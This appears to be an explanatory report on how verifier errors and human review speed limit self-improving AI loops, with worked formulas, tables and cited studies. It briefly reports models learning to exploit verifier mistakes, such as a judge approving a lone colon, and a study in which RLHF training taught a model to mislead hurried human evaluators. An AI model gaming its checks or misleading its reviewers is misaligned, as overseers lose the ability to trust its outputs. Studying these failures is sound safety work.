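# How verifier quality limits self-improving AI loops, and what happens when acceptance needs human judgement

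## What a self-improving loop is and where it decides what to keep

In a self-improving loop, an AI system produces candidates, accepts some, and uses those to improve whatever produces the next batch. The candidates can be answers to questions, training examples, changes to a codebase or whole new versions of the system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the idea to I. J. Good's argument in the 1960s for an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines of 2003, hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody could build such a system for decades. Now, according to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating automatic checkers, agents that rewrite their own code raise their scores on programming benchmarks, and Google's production infrastructure runs scheduling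 rules that the AlphaEvolve system found.

All of these systems need some way to tell a good candidate from a bad one. This choice is the accept decision, and whatever makes or informs it is a verifier, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a trained model or a person. The loop builds on its own mistakes if the verifier is bad, and has to wait if the verifier is a busy person. These problems look similar from outside because the system stops improving in both cases, but they have different causes and remedies.

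### One round, followed through

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available language model in rounds to make it better at fixing bugs. They collected 7,249 tasks from public Python projects, each with a description of the problem and tests that a correct fix should pass.

1. **Generate.** The model attempted each task ten times, reading files, running commands and finally submitting a patch. That makes about 72,000 attempts.
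2. **Decide.** The researchers ran the tests and kept an attempt only if its patch passed. 6,548 attempts survived, roughly one in eleven.
3. **Update.** They trained the model on the survivors, which made it more likely to work the way it had worked when it succeeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the share that the model resolved in a single try rose from 11% to 20%. The scores are old by now, but the recipe isn't: Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it a standard method for training agents. (They also point out what it wastes. A failed attempt may contain many good steps, and they got a larger gain by having a second model mark the bad steps and training on the rest.)

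People chose the tasks in advance and discarded any whose tests gave different results when the researchers ran them 50 times, but nobody had to read the 72,000 attempts that followed.

Golubev and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning with the same tests, and the score went to 39%. The model again makes ten attempts at each task, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If two of the ten pass, the average is 0.2, so each pass scores 0.8 above it and each failure 0.2 below it. If all ten pass or all ten fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The verifier's verdict no longer determines whether an attempt is kept for training, but it still determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely.

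Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write both kinds of update as one formula. The update aims at a new distribution over outputs:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × w(verifier's score)

For filtering, the weight w is 1 when the score clears a threshold and 0 otherwise. For a common form of reinforcement learning, w is exp(score/β), where a smaller β makes training follow the verifier more closely. If the model always gives the same output, reweighting can't help, because there are no alternatives to favor. The formula doesn't include an output's true quality, so quality affects training only through the score. Song and colleagues use the term "generation-verification gap" for the gain in average quality that comes from this reweighting.

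Agents that edit their own code follow the same three steps, although no model weights need to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues, modifies its own program, tests the modified agents on coding benchmarks, and keeps an archive of versions from which it produces more. The loop improves the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The benchmarks serve the same purpose as the test suite used by Golubev and colleagues.

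### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can reject a good candidate (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). Counting these errors requires an oracle, a trusted source of the right answer. Oracles are usually slow or expensive, so loops don't use them to check candidates.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) has usable numbers. Six language models read programs and said whether each was correct, and the study compared their verdicts with audited labels. Pooled over the six, the reviewers rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. Suppose a loop hands such a reviewer 1,000 programs of which 100 are correct:

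| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Buggy programs | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All programs | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of good candidates the verifier accepts, here 89.4%. The false positive rate is the share of bad candidates it accepts, here 1.0%. Youden's index, or J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here about 0.88. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to describe how much a model can learn from a noisy verifier. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, one no better than chance has a J of 0, and one that accepts bad candidates at a higher rate than good ones has a J below 0. J depends on the whole set-up, including the instructions. When the study asked the same six models for explanations and fixes along with their verdicts, false rejections rose to 16.0% and J fell to about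 0.83.

The base rate is the share of candidates that are good before any checking, 10% in the table. At that rate, 9 of the 98 accepted programs are buggy, or about one in eleven. If harder tasks lower the base rate to 1%, so that only 10 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the same reviewer, with the same J, accepts about 9 correct programs and 10 buggy ones. More than half of what the loop keeps is then wrong.

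A loop can compute a proxy score, which may differ from the quality people want. For example, passing tests is a proxy for fixing a bug in a way the project's maintainers would accept. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of 2024 and 2025.

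False positives are more harmful when the system being trained can learn to trigger them, which makes them exploitable errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, mentions AI judges (language models that grade outputs) that can approve a response consisting only of a colon. A single approval like this does little harm, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. If the model under training ever produces a lone colon, training will push it to produce more of them.

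### From proof checkers down to a model's own confidence

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability. Formal checkers, such as proof checkers and type systems, rank highest and are sound by construction. Execution-based checks, such as tests, compilers and benchmarks, come next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a wrong program can pass every test written for it. Learned judges rank third. They include AI judges that score against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and their reliability is limited by their own competence. The model's confidence in its own output, or the agreement among its own answers, ranks lowest. This signal is the easiest to obtain and the easiest to game. The less reliable verifiers cover more tasks, since a model can report its confidence about anything but few tasks come with a proof checker.

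Even the strongest kind of verifier has a limit. As Gupta and Joshi note, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement captures the problem someone had in mind.

The survey's main observation is that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve both use automatic evaluators from the top two levels. Systems that try to write whole research papers need verdicts on novelty and importance, and they lag behind. At the bottom, the survey describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round restarted progress.

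Chen and colleagues call this ordering a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". They also suspect that researchers favor tasks that are easy to verify because experiments on them are quick to run and publish. If so, impressive results would cluster near the top of the order even if verifier quality mattered less than it seems to. Controlled training experiments are a much better test because they hold the task fixed and change only the verifier.

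The survey then splits the human role in two. One part is checking whether a result or a proposed research direction is sound. This is a verifier's job, and people can measure how well machines do it. On a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models rated proposals too favorably to be used for initial screening. The other part is choosing what is worth checking, since a loop with a flawless proof checker can still spend years on theorems nobody needs. The ordering doesn't cover this choice, because it ranks signals for a target that someone has already picked.

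### A person is a verifier too

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) offers a different ladder, for people who write standing instructions for coding agents. Its five levels, from top to bottom, are deterministic checks, written rules, slow evidence from the field (such as a customer's response), AI judges and a human checkpoint. The human checkpoint comes last because the ladder ranks checks by how far they let a loop run unattended. Macedo classified fifty published loops by hand and found that half relied mainly on a deterministic check, eleven on an AI judge and one on a person.

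Human reviewers also make errors, so they have true and false positive rates like any other verifier. In METR's study, four maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches without knowing that their projects had merged them years before. They accepted 68%. That figure probably understates their accuracy, since they worked without the usual automated tests and rated the average patch about 90% of the way to acceptable. Much of the disagreement was over finishing touches.

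Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured the opposite error. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, including 26 wrong scores that the researchers had planted. Although they had been warned that the AI could be wrong, the experts caught only 44% of the planted errors, and they wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. If leaving a score unflagged counts as accepting it, they accepted 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.34, far below the maximum of 1. The study is small and the task is subjective (working blind, the experts agreed with each other only moderately), so the figure shouldn't be applied to code review.

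Training a model can also exploit errors in human judgement, so that people misjudge its output more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three verdicts: the oracle's, which comes from experts without time limits; that of an ordinary person in a hurry; and that of an automatic imitation of that person. They trained a model on the imitation's verdicts. Evaluators with ten minutes per program misjudged 31.3% of the original model's programs and 45.7% of the trained model's, although the trained model's programs were correct barely more often.

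Human review is also slow and costs money. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 72,000 attempts in the bug-fixing example would need about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, for a single round. Wen and colleagues paid up to nine dollars per judgement on a program.

### Plateau and queue

A loop can stall in two ways. In a plateau, it keeps accepting candidates but true quality stops rising. Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" for training runs in which the true reward stalls while the proxy keeps rising. This is hard to detect because every number the loop can compute looks healthy. In a queue, candidates arrive faster than people can judge them, even if nothing is wrong with the candidates or the judges. If a loop produces 200 changes a day and a reviewer gets through 48, the backlog grows by 152 a day.

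Macedo makes a similar distinction, listing "blocked" and "stalled" as separate end states for an agent's loop. But a detector for lack of progress won't catch every plateau if it measures progress by the proxy score.

A queue of work awaiting human review is at least visible. It forms when AI produces work faster than people can review it, the condition described in the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of one company. AI laboratories are an obvious place to look for the same delays, because Anthropic's model Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

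Adding reviewers will shorten a queue, but it will help with a plateau only if they can see quality that the existing verifier misses. A more accurate automatic verifier can help with both, provided people trust it enough to stop checking its decisions. A team that distrusts its tests may escalate every doubtful case from the automatic verifier to a person, replacing a plateau with a queue. If the reviewers then hurry to clear the backlog, they will let more bad candidates through, and the loop will build on those.

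## Theory: how verifier errors limit what a loop can gain

How many verifier errors a loop can tolerate depends on what it does with the candidates it accepts. A wrong answer to a question harms the person who asked it. A wrong training example shifts the next model slightly, and a bad change to a codebase stays there until somebody removes it. The mathematics differs between these cases, and some results that seem to contradict each other apply to different cases.

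This section uses the base rate p, the true positive rate T, the false positive rate F, and Youden's index J = T − F. Most of the examples below use a verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, so J = 0.7. Its false positive rate is much higher than those of the code reviewers in the earlier table.

### What one round can gain

Write Q(f) for the average true quality of a model f's outputs. (Song and colleagues call this J, which here already means Youden's index.) The generation-verification gap is then the change in Q when the scores of a verifier v reweight the outputs:

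gap(f, v) = Q(f reweighted by v) − Q(f)

The reweighted distribution is only a target, and training gets close to it without necessarily reaching it. Suppose the new model's average quality is within ε of the target's. Then

Q(new) − Q(f) = [Q(reweighted) − Q(f)] + [Q(new) − Q(reweighted)] ≥ gap(f, v) − ε

One round therefore gains at least the gap minus the update error. The derivation only adds and subtracts the same term, but it's useful because it separates three things a successful round needs.

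The first is variety in the quality of the outputs, so that reweighting has something to favor.

The second is a verifier whose preferences track quality. For a single prompt, the average quality after reweighting is the average of weight × quality, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the old average quality gives

gap = covariance(weight, quality) / average weight

So the gap is positive exactly when better outputs tend to get higher weights. If worse outputs tend to get higher weights, the verifier can still be useful. Song and colleagues point out that a small set of outputs with trusted labels is enough to tune the weights, including reversing them. But somebody has to supply those labels, and without them nobody would know that the weights favor worse outputs.

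The third is an update that reproduces the target. Here the error can also make the gain look larger than it is. A benchmark may require answers in a particular format, and training on accepted outputs teaches that format, so the new model can score above the target without getting better at the underlying problems. Song and colleagues therefore prefer measuring the gap itself to comparing scores before and after training.

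For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and candidates that are simply good or bad, the covariance works out to p(1−p)J. The average weight is the share of candidates that the verifier accepts. This gives

gap = p(1−p)J / [pT + (1−p)F]

With the example verifier, the gap is 0.35 at a base rate of 40% and 0.23 at a base rate of 10%. The gap is positive whenever J is positive, unless the candidates are all good or all bad.

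Even a good verifier has a small gap when there is little left to gain. At a base rate of 98%, the same verifier has a gap of only about 0.015. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the distance to the best possible quality. The verifier's relative gap is 58% at a base rate of 40% and 77% at 98%.

### Drawing more samples runs into a ceiling

The simplest way to use a verifier, which requires no training, is to generate many answers and submit one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a proof checker, this method succeeds whenever at least one correct answer is generated and accepted. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, generating more answers stops helping at a predictable point.

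Out of all candidates, a share pT are correct and accepted, and a share (1−p)F are wrong and accepted. Accepted answers are therefore correct with probability

pT / [pT + (1−p)F]

The number of samples doesn't appear in this expression. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer any more trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for N samples when the system submits a random accepted answer and counts as failing if there is none:

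success = pT/s × [1 − (1−s)^N], where s = pT + (1−p)F

The first factor is the ceiling. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. For the example verifier:

| Samples | p = 0.4: some answer is correct | p = 0.4: submitted answer is correct | p = 0.1: some answer is correct | p = 0.1: submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 41% | 26% |
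| 10 | 99% | 75% | 65% | 32% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% | 99% | 33% |

When 10% of samples are correct, a set of fifty almost always includes a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one two-thirds of the time.

The first row of the table shows that using the verifier also makes things worse when there is only one sample (36% instead of 40%), because it sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no second one to fall back on. Iyengar found the same effect in real data on software issues, where filtering patches through an AI judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% with one attempt per issue.

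The ceiling depends on the ratio F/T, while J is the difference T − F, so verifiers with equal J can have very different ceilings. For example, a verifier with T = 0.3 and F = 0 and one with T = 1 and F = 0.7 both have a J of 0.3. At a base rate of 10%, the first has a ceiling of 100%, although it needs more samples to reach it, and the second has a ceiling of 14%. More compute can make up for the first verifier's false negatives but not for the second's false positives.

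Harder tasks require a lower F. If the base rate falls from 40% to 10% and T stays at 0.9, F has to fall from 20% to about 3% to keep the ceiling at 75%.

All of this assumes a single task, or many tasks of equal difficulty, but in practice difficulty varies a lot. On 128 competition mathematics problems in Iyengar's data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never got 44 of the problems right. The formula therefore has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged, and a verifier's mistakes do most of their damage on tasks where good answers are rare.

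### What happened with real test suites

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for this ceiling in two benchmarks of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark has an ordinary test suite, which they used as the verifier, and a much more thorough extended one, which they used as the oracle. For HumanEval, they collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model.

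One problem asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounds them down to whole numbers. It passes the ordinary tests because they contain only whole numbers, but it fails the extended tests.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the ceiling on accuracy from resampling was below the share of problems that GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, solved in a single try, so they couldn't catch up however many samples they drew. The effect came largely from the subset of problems with poor tests.

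The study then added a penalty for submitting a wrong program, since a hidden bug can be worse than no program. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. Even with computing treated as free, a 4-point penalty made the best number of attempts five or fewer for all four models that the researchers examined in detail, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

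The best number of attempts is finite because, although every attempt is a fresh draw from the same model, hard tasks make up a larger share of those that remain after each rejection. The study illustrates this with a simple mathematical model fitted to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy (the Llama model gets them right 87% of the time), 42% are hard (13%), and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An accepted first attempt is correct with probability 84%. If the tests reject the first attempt, the task is probably a hard one, and an accepted second attempt is correct with probability only 58%. For an accepted third attempt, the probability falls to 42%. If a wrong program loses as many points as a correct one gains, the third attempt loses points on average.

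These results come from 2024 models on problems that are easy by today's standards, so the exact numbers have little bearing on current systems. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

The false positive rate F, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, also changes with the generator. Iyengar measured it on HumanEval's ordinary tests for 17 models, from Vicuna-7B at 1.5% to GPT-4o at 31%. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models did worse on a different measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with F = 1.5%, a strong one is right 90% of the time with F = 31%, and the tests pass every correct program. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model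 writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

This is a problem for a self-improving loop, because the loop is meant to make the generator stronger. As the loop succeeds, an unchanged test suite can become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Verifiers that output a score can partly correct for this by adjusting their acceptance threshold, which a pass/fail test suite doesn't have. Iyengar tested 19 trained scoring models and found that a stronger generator's wrong answers usually passed a fixed threshold more often. Adjusting the threshold separately for each generator removed this difference.

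### Asking the verifier again

Running a verifier several times and taking the majority verdict removes mistakes that vary from one call to the next, but it makes mistakes that occur on most calls even more likely.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates for one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates for a majority of k calls. Since the ceiling depends only on F/T, k calls lower it exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

that is, when voting inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A rise in F alone isn't enough to show harm.

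In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and a judge accepts each of them on 75% of calls. The other 40% are clumsy, and the judge accepts each of them on 5% of calls. With a single call, the judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. With a vote over very many calls, it accepts every persuasive one and no clumsy one, so F rises from 47% to 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, voting leaves T at 90%, and at a base rate of 40% the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. If the judge instead accepts each correct answer on 60% of calls, voting raises T from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% despite the same increase in F.

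Real judges do both. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, replacing a single AI judge call with a majority vote over nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and that of correct ones by 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems but was flat on average, and the final success rate hardly moved. A third of the wrong answers were convincing enough that at least six of the eight judges in the pool accepted them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

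Submitting the highest-scoring answer, instead of any accepted answer, has the same kind of limit. With enough samples, the success rate approaches the proportion of correct answers among those at the top of the scoring scale. If a verifier scores some wrong answers as high as correct ones, more samples will turn up more of those wrong answers. One combined score from many verifiers reached 86–93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges, but it reached only about 43% on GPQA, worse than a single call to a judge.

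### When accepted changes stay

A loop that edits its own code, or adds to a library it will use later, keeps every accepted change, good or bad. None of the papers cited here gives a formula for this case, so the following illustration is this report's own, built from the same quantities.

Let an accepted good change improve the system by g, and an accepted bad change make it worse by h. Rejected changes do nothing. The expected progress per candidate is then

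pTg − (1−p)Fh

Take g = 1 and h = 0.5, so that a bad change does half as much harm as a good one does good. With the example verifier:

| Base rate p | Gain from good changes | Loss from bad changes | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.095 | −0.05 |

The verifier is the same in every row, but good candidates become rarer, as they might once a system has made the easy improvements. Progress therefore falls from 0.30 to exactly zero, which is a plateau in the sense used earlier. At a base rate of 10%, the loop still accepts 27% of the candidates it produces, so the number of accepted changes keeps rising even though the system does not improve on average. Below 10%, each further round makes the system worse on average.

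Progress is zero when the base rate of good candidates is Fh/(Tg + Fh). Halving F lowers this point from 10% to about 5%, while raising T to 1 lowers it only to 9%. If good candidates keep getting rarer, F/T has to keep shrinking for progress to continue.

Adding a human reviewer can end the plateau, but progress may then be limited by how fast that person can review. Suppose a flawless reviewer checks every change the verifier accepts. No bad change gets through, so the loop improves again. But if the base rate of good changes is 40%, the reviewer reads 1.3 changes for every good one, and at 10% the reviewer reads three.

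The formula is crude because it treats gains and harms as fixed and independent, whereas a bug can sit harmlessly for months or break everything at once. A loop that can find and undo its past mistakes has a smaller h, and h matters exactly as much as F. Where mistakes are easy to undo, a verifier that accepts a fair number of bad changes may be good enough.

### Reinforcement learning: the sign of J gives the direction

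Rad and colleagues reach a much more cheerful conclusion for reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with its group's average. In their idealized model, any verifier with J above zero eventually gets the system to the right answer. (They follow the share of bad answers. The version here follows the share of good ones, p, to match the rest.)

An accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. The average reward is the acceptance rate, q = pT + (1−p)F, and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1−q)). An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, divided by σ.

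Good answers have an average reward of T. Since T − q = (1−p)J and F − q = −pJ,

average advantage of a good answer = (1−p)J/σ

average advantage of a bad answer = −pJ/σ

The difference between the averages for good and bad answers is J/σ. With the example verifier at a base rate of 40%, a good answer averages +0.84 and a bad one −0.56. If J is negative, the signs swap and training favors bad answers.

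The model's tendency to give good answers depends on an internal score z, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A good answer turns up with probability p and moves z by (1−p) times its advantage. A bad one turns up with probability 1−p and moves z by −p times its advantage. Adding these gives an average push on z of p(1−p)J/σ. A small change in z then changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again. With η for the learning rate, the result is

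rate of change of p = η × (J/σ) × p²(1−p)²

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right-hand side except J is positive. The sign of J therefore decides whether good answers become more or less common, and its size affects how fast. When J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". In their training runs with artificial noise, the direction changed around J = 0, as predicted.

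The speed also depends heavily on p. For the example verifier, progress at a base rate of 10% is about six times slower than at 40%, and at 1% it is nearly 500 times slower. In a real training run with a finite budget, progress that slow would look like a plateau.

The speed of improvement also depends on which kind of mistake the verifier makes, because that affects σ. A verifier with T = 0.7 and F = 0 has the same J, 0.7, as one with T = 1 and F = 0.3. But at a base rate of 1%, the first improves the model more than five times as fast, according to the equation. When almost every answer is wrong, a 30% false positive rate means that far more wrong answers than right ones are rewarded. Near the end of training, when nearly all answers are correct, false negatives are the main source of noise. Rad and colleagues show that they slow the last stage of improvement, so that the remaining share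 of bad answers shrinks like 1/t over training time t, instead of 1/t².

In practice, false positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with noise added to the verifier. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 when the verifier wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones. The differences are small, but the order was the same at 5% noise.

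Many training recipes also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Training then settles at an intermediate share of good answers, where the rewards and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that share closer to where the model began. So with the penalty, verifier quality affects where training ends up as well as how long it takes.

### Why a positive J is enough in one case and not in the other

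With T = 0.9, F = 0.2 and a base rate of 10%, the illustration of lasting changes gives zero progress, while Rad and colleagues' equation gives steady improvement. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because they are based on different assumptions.

Part of the explanation is that the two cases use different comparisons. In reinforcement learning of this kind, a verifier helps if it makes good answers look better than the average answer, which any J above zero does. A lasting change, however, has to be better than making no change. At a base rate of 10%, the average candidate in the illustration is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35. The average accepted candidate is worth 0, which is much better, but the loop still gains nothing by accepting it.

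The other part is that, in the idealized training model, each wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance every time it comes up, so no particular wrong answer has a lasting advantage. Suppose the model trains only on accepted answers, learns to reproduce them perfectly, and then generates a new batch for the same verifier. Each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by T/F, here 4.5. Starting from 10%, the share of good answers rises to 33%, which is the ceiling for repeated sampling without further training, and then to 69%, 91% and 98%.

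Suppose instead that the verifier makes the same mistakes every round. It always accepts the same 20% of wrong answers and the same 90% of correct ones, and rejects the rest. A test suite that lacks a particular test behaves this way, because it always passes the same wrong answers. The first round still raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 33%. But the model now produces only answers that pass, so the verifier accepts everything in the second round, and the share stays at 33% in every later round. Among these answers, T and F are both 1, so J is zero.

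This is consistent with Rad and colleagues, whose equation gives the direction of training at each moment. They note that T and F may drift as the model changes. A J above zero is enough as long as it stays there, but a J measured before training doesn't guarantee that it will. If the model can learn which mistakes the verifier always accepts, those mistakes are the exploitable errors described earlier, and the model will find them during training.

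Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the verifier. *The Illusion of Diversity* also uses constant error rates, and it states that its analysis doesn't cover errors that depend on the particular answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the question using test suites with natural rather than artificial gaps. The suites accepted too much but still had a J above zero, and, as the theory implies, training didn't increase the share of false positives in any of three model families. The share fell in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long, whereas the theory predicts that it eventually falls to zero. The false positives were also unevenly spread, with real bugs earning rewards mostly on a predictable set of tasks. Even when the average J is above zero, training can reinforce wrong answers on some tasks.

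### Answers that never come up

Every formula so far depends on p, and none gives any improvement when p is zero. Repeated sampling never submits a correct answer, filtering has no correct answers to keep, and the rate of change in the training equation is zero. Even a perfect verifier doesn't help, because it has nothing to accept. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can sharpen and reweight approaches the model already has, but can't reliably take it beyond them.

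*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyzes the two limits together for methods that sample from a model without training it. How far a method falls short of the best possible result depends jointly on the generator's coverage (how much probability it gives to good answers) and the verifier's trade-off between true and false positives. Improving one does not remove the limit set by the other.

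A very small p is nearly as bad as zero. If one answer in a hundred is correct, about 90% of groups of ten contain no correct answer. The model learns nothing from those groups if the verifier is perfect, but with F = 0.2 the verifier typically accepts two of the ten wrong answers, and training reinforces them. The effects mostly cancel out over many groups if the verifier's mistakes are random, but they add up if it keeps making the same mistake.

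Training can also make answers that the AI could already produce rarer. In Rad and colleagues' model, correct approaches to a problem compete, and the one that starts out most common crowds out the rest. The trained AI becomes more reliable on problems where that approach works, but may rarely produce the different approach that a later problem needs. Because each round starts by drawing on varied answers, losing variety in one round can limit the next.

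### When the generator catches up with its verifier

In the calculations so far, the verifier is separate from the generator and has its own error rates. Many loops use the same model to generate and judge answers, so both abilities change during training. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap falls to about zero within a few rounds of such training.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with a pair of equations. They compare the answer that a model gives straight away with the one it picks after generating several and scoring them. For each, they measure the model's uncertainty, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. Lower is better. Call the uncertainty of the direct answer U_s (for solver) and that of the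 chosen answer U_v (for verifier). The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and it drives both:

rate of change of U_s = −α(kG − b)

rate of change of U_v = −β(kG − b)

Here k and b are constants fitted to data, and α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap shrinks exponentially toward b/k during training, and progress slows as it shrinks. If b is positive, the gap settles above zero, and improvement stops while the model is still somewhat better at choosing answers than at producing them.

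If b = 0 and α is three times β, a solver that starts at 1.0 and a verifier that starts at 0.6 both end up at 0.4. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start because the verifier also improves, but the solver can't overtake the verifier. If the verifier had started at 0.5, both would have ended up at 0.25.

Sun and colleagues say they chose these equations because they fit, rather than deriving them from how training works. Exponential curves did fit well, explaining more than 90% of the variation in one small model's uncertainty over ten rounds of training on mathematics problems. But the equations also imply that a worse solver can end up better, because a larger gap between solver and verifier drives more improvement in both. With the verifier starting at 0.6, a solver that starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0 finishes at 0.3 instead of 0.4. That is hard to believe over any wide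 range, so the equations are safer as a description of how a run slows down than as a forecast of where different models will finish.

Uncertainty is also a proxy score. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in these experiments, but training a model on the answers it already favors can make it very confident in a wrong answer.

If the gap drives progress, a stalled loop needs a better verifier from outside. Sun and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's chosen answers with answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. In their equations, the total amount of outside help matters, but its timing has almost no effect. The experiments roughly matched this, with results differing by at most about two percentage points whether the outside answers were introduced early, late or evenly. The benefit depended on the task. On harder competition problems, the outside answers raised two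 small models' accuracy by about 1 and 3 points over training on their own answers alone. On grade-school problems, which both models already solved almost 90% of the time after self-training, one gained 0.1 points and the other lost 0.8.

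## Theory: what no automatic accept decision can guarantee

The calculations so far take a verifier's error rates as given. A verifier that makes no errors would be better, and the Gödel machine mentioned earlier (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*) is built around one, since it requires a proof before every rewrite.

The machine starts with two programs, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and a utility function, which puts a number on success. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof also has to show that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting for a better rewrite. When the searcher finds such a proof,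 the machine switches, and the new code can replace any of the old code, including the searcher.

Some of these proofs could be short. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the searcher with a change that takes almost no time to install. But the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, either because the proof takes too long to find or because none exists. (Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.) Humans often adopt unproven improvements after trying them out, so Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much without a proof either isn't quite right.

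### Why later systems test instead of proving

Later self-improving systems also try changes out. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it "impossible in practice" to prove that most changes are beneficial. Even a useful-sounding change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Their system relies on benchmark scores instead, and over 80 rounds its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

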